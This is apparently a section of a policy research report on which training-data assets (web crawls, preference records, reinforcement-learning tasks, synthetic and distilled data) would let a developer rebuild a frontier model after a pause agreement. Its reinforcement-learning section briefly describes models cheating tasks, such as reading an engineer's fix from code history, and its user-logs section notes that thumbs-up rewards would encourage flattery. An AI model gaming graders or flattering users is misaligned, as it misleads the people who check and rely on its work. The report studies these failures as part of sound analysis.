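Some sites would be closed to a new crawl. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, by name, to stay off some or all of their pages. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined these files for 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. In April 2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive. A year later, the share was 5–7%. For the roughly 4,000 largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites among them it reached nearly 45%.

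Those figures overstate the problem for any one developer, because a site counts as closed if it blocks even one crawler on the list. Among the largest sources of C4, sites that blocked OpenAI held 26% of the tokens, while sites that blocked Google's AI crawler held 10%. Fewer sites would block a little-known developer by name. But terms of service that forbid crawling or AI training cover about 45% of the tokens in C4.

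Later measurements also find that popular sites are much more likely to opt out. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% to 3.8% by country, but sites on a list of popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The two studies cover different sites, so the lower figures in the second do not mean that sites have lifted their restrictions.

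A few companies could close many sites to AI training at once during a pause. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, added an opt-out from AI training to most of its customers' sites in August or September 2026. Owners could change the setting, but the default accounted for 78% of the opt-outs Lawenda found on Czech sites.

The closures would also change the kind of text in a new crawl. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that reputable news sites kept blocking more AI crawlers in their robots.txt files between 2023 and 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. Lawenda gives the paper's overall figures as 60% of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler, against 9% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeyed the files would have to filter a new crawl more carefully to get the same mix of news as before.

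Robots.txt is only a request, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore it. A state breaking a pause agreement probably wouldn't worry about it either. Blocks in the network are harder to get around. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Lawenda describes a narrower change, in which Cloudflare asks new customers whether to block AI crawlers. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so studies of those files miss them.

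Old archives still contain pages from before a site closed to crawlers, but new ones will have more gaps. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so it skips pages that sites tell it not to crawl. Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local American news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access, though no publisher had confirmed that an AI company took its stories from the Internet Archive. Common Crawl's monthly archive also shrank from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 (*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 2.14 billion in August 2026. The October archive was unusually large, but the August 2026 archive was also smaller than the one from August 2025, which had 2.44 billion pages. The cause of the decline is unclear.

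Other pages disappear. SAN cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. At a steady rate, that is a loss of nearly 5% a year, so about a fifth of today's pages would disappear during a five-year pause, though some would survive in the archives.

A new crawl would also pick up text generated by language models. Li and colleagues left out pages from after 2022 partly to avoid such text. An older corpus is more valuable because it predates much of this text, but developers' private copies are not the only source, since Common Crawl covers the same years.

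### How a stored corpus ages

Keeping the corpus also has a drawback, because the facts in it go out of date. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured this with their four versions of C4. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each version, then trained each model further on five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers. The tasks had separate training and test examples for different years, so the researchers could vary the age of the original corpus and the age of the later training examples independently.

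Each year between the corpus and the test lowered the score by 0.41 points on average, and each year between the later training examples and the test lowered it by 2.84 points. Recent examples did not make up for an old corpus, and the loss was greater when the corpus was older than the test than when it was newer. If the yearly loss stayed the same, a corpus left unused for five years would lower scores on tasks like these by about two points.

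The loss could be larger for a frontier model, though the researchers did not test anything near that size. In a model with 20 million weights, the average loss from an old corpus was 0.08 points a year, a fifth of the loss in the larger model. The researchers suggest that very small models may be unable to use the subtle clues about dates in their training text.

An ageing corpus matters less than these results suggest if a rebuilder only wants to get back to the old frontier. The rebuilder would be trying to match models from before the pause, and data from that period is well suited to tests from the same time. In the same experiment, models trained on the 2022 corpus did worse on tests from the Obama years than models trained on older text. An outdated corpus would be a bigger problem for a developer who wanted to sell the rebuilt model, but that developer could mix in recent pages.

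A stored corpus could also lose its lead over public corpora if those kept improving during a pause. An agreement that restricted research on data would slow that improvement.

A filtering pipeline relies on code libraries and cloud services that other people maintain, so a team that reopened it after several years would probably have to repair it before it ran. Plain text does not have this problem, but a developer that stored the corpus only as tokens would need the tokenizer to turn them back into text.

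### The cost of writing a corpus

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what developers would have to pay people to write their training data from scratch. They assumed that a person types 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, about a fifth of a cent per word, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens (about 7.5 trillion English words) would cost $16 billion.

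A study of 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 estimated that writing their training data would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate is deliberately low. Its method would put the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, but the 15th edition actually cost $32 million, excluding printing.

The estimate covers what developers might owe writers. It would be a mistake to use it as the cost of a rebuild, because a rebuilder would copy text that already exists. Kandpal and Raffel note that developers have collected most of their training data for virtually nothing. Even the Spirit records, which Google had to buy, were cheap by this standard. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, $10 million would pay people to type about eight words for each email and chat message in the collection. A rebuilder would face the cost of writing only where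 no copy of the text survived.

### What a rebuilder would miss

The importance of a missing source depends on what it contributes to the model and how hard it is to replace. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested what different kinds of source contribute by training one model on the whole Pile corpus and nine others on versions that each left out one kind. They then compared the models on 27 sets of questions.

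| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (other web pages) | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 |

The questions did not require programming, so the result for code is weak evidence about modern models that have to write software. The models tested were also small by frontier standards. But the table suggests that a rebuilder could leave out several specialised sources and still train a model that answers general questions about as well.

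Common Crawl text made the largest difference and is also the easiest to get back. Downloading it again would take days or weeks, plus the time to filter it if no public corpus was good enough, but this would not delay a rebuilder who was still waiting for chips.

Books are more likely to cause a delay, since they contributed a lot for their size and someone would have to scan or license them again. But a rebuilder could begin pretraining on web text and add books later, because developers already train in stages, as Ettinger and colleagues did with Dolma 3.

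Pages that only the developer had crawled might be gone for good if their sites have since closed or vanished. Because so much other web text exists, losing them would probably matter most for particular subjects and languages. Business records and user logs would be the hardest to replace, because people have to do the work or use the product before the data exists. Losing them would be more likely to slow post-training than pretraining, since they are mainly used to teach a model to carry out practical tasks. Developers have not published how much worse a frontier model would be without this data.

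## What do preference data and reinforcement-learning tasks preserve?

Developers use both preference data and reinforcement-learning tasks in post-training. Preference data records how judges rated the answers of particular models, so it loses value as models change. But a reinforcement-learning task need not contain any model's answers, so a developer can reuse it to train the next model.

### From a preference to a training signal

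Developers usually turn preference records, each a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each answer a score *r*, called its reward, and assumes that

*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

The probability of choosing each answer depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is zero, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer. If answer *a*'s reward is higher by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of choosing it, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

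A developer can use the formula to train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number. For each record, the training program computes a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so the records that the reward model gets wrong change it most. The finished reward model can score answers that no judge has seen. The developer then has the chat model write new answers and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

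Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It sets *r*(*a*) to β ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)), where π(*a*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(*a*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The developer can then calculate the penalty directly from stored pairs, and training makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a set of open models from the Allen Institute, compares DPO with reinforcement learning. The scores were similar, but DPO took about 4 hours on one server and reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two.

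### Why preference records age

A stronger model makes different mistakes. It learns little from an old record if it would never write the rejected answer, and the record contains nothing about the mistakes it does make. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) measures this mismatch with 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In 84% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model, the model gave a higher probability to an answer it had written itself than to a stored one.

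The Tulu researchers took the prompts from three public datasets and replaced the answers and judgments. For each prompt, four models wrote new answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Models trained on the new versions scored higher than models trained on the originals. The judge had changed as well as the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's age. But the researchers' final mix also beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for a model with 8 billion weights and by 3.3 points for one with 70 billion. They suspect that the larger model gained more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's answers.

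Newer evidence comes from Meta, which trained 15 successive versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well reward models predicted annotators' choices in four batches of preference data from late 2024. Meta trained each reward model on all the batches up to a given date. Random guessing would score 50%.

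| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September reward model had lost most of its advantage over guessing. But the old records did no harm. Meta also trained the December model on them, and it did as well on the September batch as on the December batch. Changes in the chat model probably explain only part of the September model's decline, because Meta was also adding features such as image generation and adjusting what it asked annotators.

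A reward model can also become outdated during a single training run, as the chat model moves away from the answers the judges saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which the reward model is retrained during the run, with more weight given to old records that resemble what the chat model now writes. This requires the probability that the original model gave to each stored answer, so a developer that had deleted the original weights could use the method only if it had saved those probabilities.

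The new judgments also have to come from a source other than the scoring system being updated. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked how closely a frozen scoring system agreed with outside judges in an experiment with image generators. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Updating the scoring system with its own labels restored less agreement each time, with the correlation peaking at 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth.

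Old preference data might help a rebuilder more than a developer moving on to a more advanced model, because a model trained on the same corpus would probably repeat some of the lost model's mistakes. None of these experiments tested that, and one result gives reason to doubt it. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from preference pairs written by a different model, and often nothing, while pairs made from its own answers helped in most settings.

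The prompts and the instructions to judges should stay useful longer than the answers. Nie and colleagues credit consistent instructions for letting them combine their batches without conflict. A rebuilder with the prompts, the instructions and a capable model as judge could create new records that fit the new model. The choice of judge may not matter much, since the Tulu researchers had five models judge the same answers and the resulting scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

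### User logs

Developers get many of their prompts from user logs. Meta's system produced millions of conversations, far more than annotators could read. Nie and colleagues first removed private and unsafe material, then used a small model to find near-duplicate prompts and discarded the extras. They also capped any one character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters didn't dominate. Annotators then compared possible replies to the remaining conversations.

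Users' reactions were less useful than their prompts. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used those predictions only to help choose among answers for later training, not directly as rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model tended to say thank you or good night, so rewarding a thumbs-up would have encouraged flattery.

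Logs also become less useful as they age. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version and, separately, on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among people who used the service. Engagement measures how much people chat, not the model's ability, so the loss from using older prompts could be quite different for a model that writes code.

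Old logs may carry over the habits of the model that produced them, because they contain its replies. In another of Meta's experiments, the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, even though the researchers had hidden emojis from the reward model. The chat model was copying them from earlier turns in the conversations. A rebuilder would therefore have to clean old logs before using them. Privacy terms may also limit which logs remain available, though courts can require a company to keep more, as one did with ChatGPT's logs.

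### Reinforcement-learning tasks

In a reinforcement-learning task, the environment is the setting in which the model acts, and the grader is the program or judge that scores its attempts. An environment might be a copy of a website, though some mathematics problems need only a correct answer to compare attempts with. A grader can be a language model that follows a marking scheme.

*Tulu 3* describes a simple version. Its 29,946 tasks consist of mathematics problems and instructions that software can check, such as a required format. A correct response earns 10 points and any other earns zero. About half the tasks came from two mathematics collections published in 2021. Those problems were still useful in 2024 for training models much stronger than any that existed when the problems were written.

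A data vendor can build a coding task from a bug that has already been fixed. Suppose a company's calendar program displayed events on 29 February a day late until an engineer fixed it. A vendor buys the company's code, including the history of the bug and the fix. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that vendors spend heavily on such code. The vendor restores the version from just before the fix and packages it with an operating system and programming tools. The prompt asks the model to make events on 29 February appear on the right day.

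The model reads the files, runs the program, edits the code and signals when it is finished. The grader then runs two sets of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. An attempt scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise.

The model might make 64 separate attempts and succeed in 16. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The training algorithm uses these differences to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The developer can save the successful attempts as worked examples, which are a form of synthetic data, but the task itself does not change, so the next model can start from the same broken program.

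Much of the work goes into preventing cheating. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, and heard that resistance to cheating was the most important sign of quality. In the calendar task, for example, a model could look up the engineer's fix in the code's later history if the vendor forgot to remove that history. Vendors test repeatedly to find such loopholes. A stored task preserves the result of that testing, while someone with only the prompt would have to do the testing again.

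### When a task stops being useful

A task teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same score, since there is then no difference for the algorithm to learn from. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With 64 attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 73% when the model succeeds 2% of the time, but only 6% when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. The same figures apply at success rates of 98% and 99.9%. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a task to have a success rate of at least 2–3% at the start of training, and one said that a developer might drop it at around 70%. At 70%, nearly every group of 64 attempts still contains both successes and failures, so the developer would be dropping a task that still works in order to spend computing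 on harder problems.

This matters for a rebuild because a newly pretrained model would be weaker than the finished model it was meant to replace. Tasks that had become too easy for the old model would be useful again at the start, and harder ones would become useful as the new model improved. A developer that had kept every task, including those it no longer used, would already have a sequence from easy to hard. If the old model had rarely solved the hardest tasks, they would also help the developer surpass it.

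Some reinforcement-learning tasks use a language model as the grader. If the developer had deleted that model's weights, only the marking scheme would remain, and the rebuilder would have to check that a different model applied it in the same way. Tasks graded by ordinary software tests do not have this problem.

### What the stock costs

Little is publicly known about how many tasks frontier developers hold. Prices are better known, although most come from anonymous sources. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported the price of simple website copies. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much compute a developer spends on each task.

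| Item | Reported figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000; $20,000 in rare cases | Several unnamed interviewees |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One unnamed interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Two unnamed founders |
| Computing used on one task | $2,400 | Mechanize |

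The last figure assumes that the developer uses the task in five runs, with 64 attempts per run and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells environments and argues that developers should pay more for them, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less than that. At the prices in the table, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on environments. But $1 billion is still small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

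Mercor, a vendor that hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and judge training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from developers of general-purpose models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. They cover evaluation and preference work as well as tasks.

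ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that also supply Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, and notes that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more such customers, according to two unnamed people in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

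### The Mercor breach

A breach in March 2026 showed that some of this data is held by Mercor, an AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI. Hackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to language models. The versions were online for only 40 minutes, but that was long enough to compromise Mercor, according to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data.

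The size of the claimed theft is a poor guide to how much training data leaked. The hackers claimed to have about 3 terabytes of recorded job interviews, 939 gigabytes of source code and 211 gigabytes of user records, according to Clubic. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much annotated data they had. They reportedly asked $1 million for a copy, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. That would be a bargain if the files contained much of the contractors' work, but the low price could also mean that the files contained little of it.

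The customers' reactions are better evidence that developers treat this material as secret. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. According to Clubic, developers worried less about the personal data than about their labelling instructions, criteria for choosing data and training strategies. A competitor that learned these could commission similar data without working out what to ask for.

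The breach also showed that Mercor was working for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. Some copies of the tasks probably exist outside the developers, because vendors need working files and can sell the same non-exclusive task to several customers. Mercor's contracts are private, however, so the breach does not prove that it kept copies of everything it delivered. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that it trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. Mercor called the allegations speculative. If a pause agreement required developers to delete their tasks, a rebuilder might still get many of them from a vendor, possibly in another country.

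### How long would it take to commission the stock again?

Preference data would be the fastest to replace. Meta's four batches arrived three to six weeks apart, and a developer that used models as judges could probably work faster. A developer rebuilding its model would need new judgments for that model anyway, so losing the old ones should delay it by weeks at most, if it still had prompts and a capable judge.

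Tasks would take longer. At its June 2026 rate, Mercor would need six months to do $1 billion of work, even if it did nothing else. A second vendor of the same size would cut that to three months. Barber and Denain also describe many smaller vendors and growing teams inside AI companies. Labour is available too, since Mercor alone hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant.

Checking the work and setting its difficulty would constrain a rebuilder more than money or the supply of contractors. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to hire them. Vendors also set a task's difficulty by having a model attempt it. After a deletion, no model near the old frontier would be available, so vendors could not properly adjust the hardest tasks until the rebuild was well advanced. A rebuilder could perhaps have a useful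 set within three to six months and something like the old stock in about a year, though this is a guess and assumes that the vendors are still in business.

The vendors might not survive a long pause. A company that gets 91% of its revenue from model developers would lose most of its customers if those developers stopped making new models, and its contractors would find other work. Mercor expects other kinds of customer to bring in more than half its revenue by 2028, which would help it survive, though this is a forecast it gave to investors. If the vendors closed, a rebuilder would have to recreate their systems for recruiting contractors and checking their work before it could order tasks in large numbers.

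A developer could order tasks on the first day of rebuilding, so if assembling the chips and pretraining the model took a year, the tasks would probably be ready in time. If the developer already had the chips and a stored corpus, and pretraining took three months, waiting for the missing tasks could delay post-training by several more months. The developer would probably start with the first tasks to arrive, which would shorten the delay.

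## What does a stock of synthetic data preserve?

A rebuilder who has lost synthetic data needs another model that can generate equally useful text. A very small model could replace most of the synthetic text in pretraining corpora. But replacing records of a frontier model solving hard problems may require the model that the agreement required its owner to delete.

### How developers make it

The most common way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to rewrite web pages. A developer gives a model a page and asks for the same information in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. A developer can also have a large model write textbooks and stories from its own knowledge.

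For *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained small models on equal parts web text and synthetic text. Models trained with Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, averaged 47.1% on 14 tests. Those trained with plain summaries of web pages averaged 46.7%, and those trained on web text alone averaged 45.5%. Most of Cosmopedia's small benefit may therefore have come from packing information into fewer words, which does not require a model with unusual knowledge.

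Developers also generate new problems. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how Nvidia made a set of science questions for pretraining. Nvidia selected about 14 million technically sound, university-level web documents, ordered them so that any cutoff would leave a wide range of subjects, and used the first 4.5 million. Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, read a passage of up to 4,096 characters from each document and wrote a difficult question that made sense without the passage. The model then answered the question without the passage. After removing phrases typical of that model, Nvidia had 4.3 million questions with reasoning and answers, totaling 31.7 billion tokens.

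None of those steps checks an answer against a known solution, as developers often can in mathematics and programming.

A third method is to save a strong model's reasoning along with its answers, usually only from its successful attempts. Training another model on these records is a form of distillation, which means using one model's output to train another.

### A rewriting pipeline

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe a complete rewriting pipeline and its cost. They used SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, to rewrite web pages from FineWeb, a public corpus, in four formats: mathematical word problems with solutions, tables with a question about them, lists of common questions, and tutorials. The resulting corpus, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 H100 hours to generate, which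 would cost about $29,000 at $2 an hour.

To test the text, the researchers trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half original. The model trained on the table format averaged 17.2 across 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline. In an earlier trial of the table format, scores rose by almost 19 points on one reading test but fell on a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues caution that scores may have improved partly because the synthetic text resembles the tests.

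Using a larger model to write the synthetic text did not help much. Niklaus and colleagues had versions of Google's Gemma 3 rewrite pages as word problems. A model trained on text from the version with 1 billion weights scored 15.3, compared with 14.8 for text from the version with 27 billion. Results were similar when they trained models of up to 6.2 billion weights, although a more complicated instruction worked better with a writer of 4 billion weights. DatologyAI also found little benefit from writers above 3 billion weights.

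Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more than how carefully the model that wrote it followed instructions. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 word problems from a small Qwen3 model and found that 7,619 began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed instructions less carefully, and only 68% of a sample of its problems had complete solutions, but models learned more from its text.

### What rewritten text saves

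DatologyAI reports that training on a mix containing its own rewritten text takes much less compute. A model with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens of the mix to match the score of the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, which is a compute multiplier of 7.7. But DatologyAI had rewritten pages from a well-filtered corpus, so part of the gain came from filtering. The multiplier was 2.7 over a mix containing Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, which also came from well-filtered pages. Both figures leave out the compute used to write the text, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in them.

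Rewriting can also help a large training run that would otherwise have to repeat its best documents. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested this for *Kimi K2* (2025). An early version of the model scored 23.8% on short factual questions after ten passes over the same wiki text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritings. To rewrite a long document, Moonshot's pipeline splits it into pieces, rewrites them in order with the earlier text as context, joins them and checks the result against the original. Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice, and it lists invented facts among the unsolved problems of using the method more widely.

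A stock of rewritten text can run to trillions of tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing the data for Trinity Large, an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rewritten web text.

A rebuilder who lost such a stock could still replace it quickly. At the speed of the FinePhrase pipeline, writing 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 H100 hours, or two and a half hours on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It would take about three days at the speed Niklaus and colleagues also report for an older pipeline, which used a model with 70 billion weights. The rebuilder would need the original pages, the instructions and a small model. A pause aimed at frontier systems would probably leave many suitable small models in circulation.

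### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

Records of a frontier model's reasoning would be harder to replace. The best-known public case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek made 804,745 training examples.

DeepSeek's researchers took a version of R1 that had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning and used it to answer each problem several times. Software checked some answers against rules, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, compared others with reference answers. The researchers kept only correct answers and removed reasoning that was hard to read or mixed languages. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other work, some of them from V3's training data.

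The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens and would take up about 17 gigabytes as plain text. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus had 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many. Training DeepSeek-V3 on the examples once would therefore take about 0.03% of the computing needed to pretrain it.

DeepSeek then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the examples, without any reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that these models did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Once the examples existed, the training did not use R1's weights, so a developer could have deleted R1 and still used its text to teach a model of a different design.

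### How much skill the records carry

A much smaller set can also have a large effect. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then selected 1,000 from 50 subject areas. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

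The table compares the resulting model, s1-32B, with others of the same size and with R1. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Not applicable | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
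| s1-32B | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 from R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 from DeepSeek | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not applicable | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The first two models solved 8 and 17 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Two of the 17 came from a technique that makes s1-32B keep working when it would otherwise stop. Gemini itself solved 18. Small differences between these scores mean little because the test has so few problems and the scores come from different reports.

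If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a fair starting point, training on DeepSeek's examples closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, possibly because a way of working through problems is easier to pass on than a large store of scientific knowledge. R1 has about 20 times as many weights as the distilled model, so it can store more facts.

The s1 examples support this explanation. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of their answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. The thousand examples also cover very little mathematics. Training on them probably helped the model apply what it had already learned, by working for longer and checking its steps.

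Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that s1's score rises as it uses more tokens on a problem, but this is weaker evidence that the examples helped than the higher scores in the table. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had not learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The pattern came mainly from cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the score when few tokens are allowed.

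A stock of reasoning also reflects the model at only one point in its training. DeepSeek made its examples before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, so they contain none of what R1 learned in that round. DeepSeek's full-size model scored 78.1% on AIME after training on the examples, and the final round raised that only to 79.8%. But the same round raised its score on ArenaHard, which measures how well a model handles users' requests, from 75.6 to 92.3.

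### The part played by the base model

All the distilled models in the table started from a capable pretrained model. Someone with only the 17 gigabytes of examples would still have to pretrain a model or find one. In a rebuild, reasoning records would shorten post-training, and rewritten web text could reduce the computing needed for pretraining.

A strong enough base model may not need the records. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, using reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, nearly matching R1, though its answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power bring it out.

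This suggests that a rebuilder who had lost the frontier model's reasoning could recover much of the skill from reinforcement-learning tasks, though this would take more computing. But DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and a lot of reasoning about mathematics and code. The base model may have learned some of its reasoning from that text, so the experiment does not show what would happen without any help from earlier models.

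A small set of records can also limit a large model's performance. An early version of R1, trained on examples that people and DeepSeek-V3 had edited to read more naturally, scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the set. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. In a frontier rebuild, a few thousand records would probably help start post-training but would not replace the rest of it.

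The time a larger stock would save is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 is far behind the current frontier, and its examples mostly concern problems with short answers that software can check. Developers now want models to carry out long projects with many tools. Records of that work would be longer and more varied, and there is less public evidence on how well they transfer.

### Text that has already spread

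Developers now routinely train models on text written by other developers' models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several research groups that built their own datasets of R1's reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, and used them to train smaller models. Nvidia included answers from R1 in the pretraining corpus of Nemotron 3 Nano.

Nvidia's published data has in turn become a large part of other models' training data. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, which include both filtered and synthetic text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.2-trillion-token corpus that combines Nemotron data with new synthetic text from stronger open models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on a Nemotron collection written partly by DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

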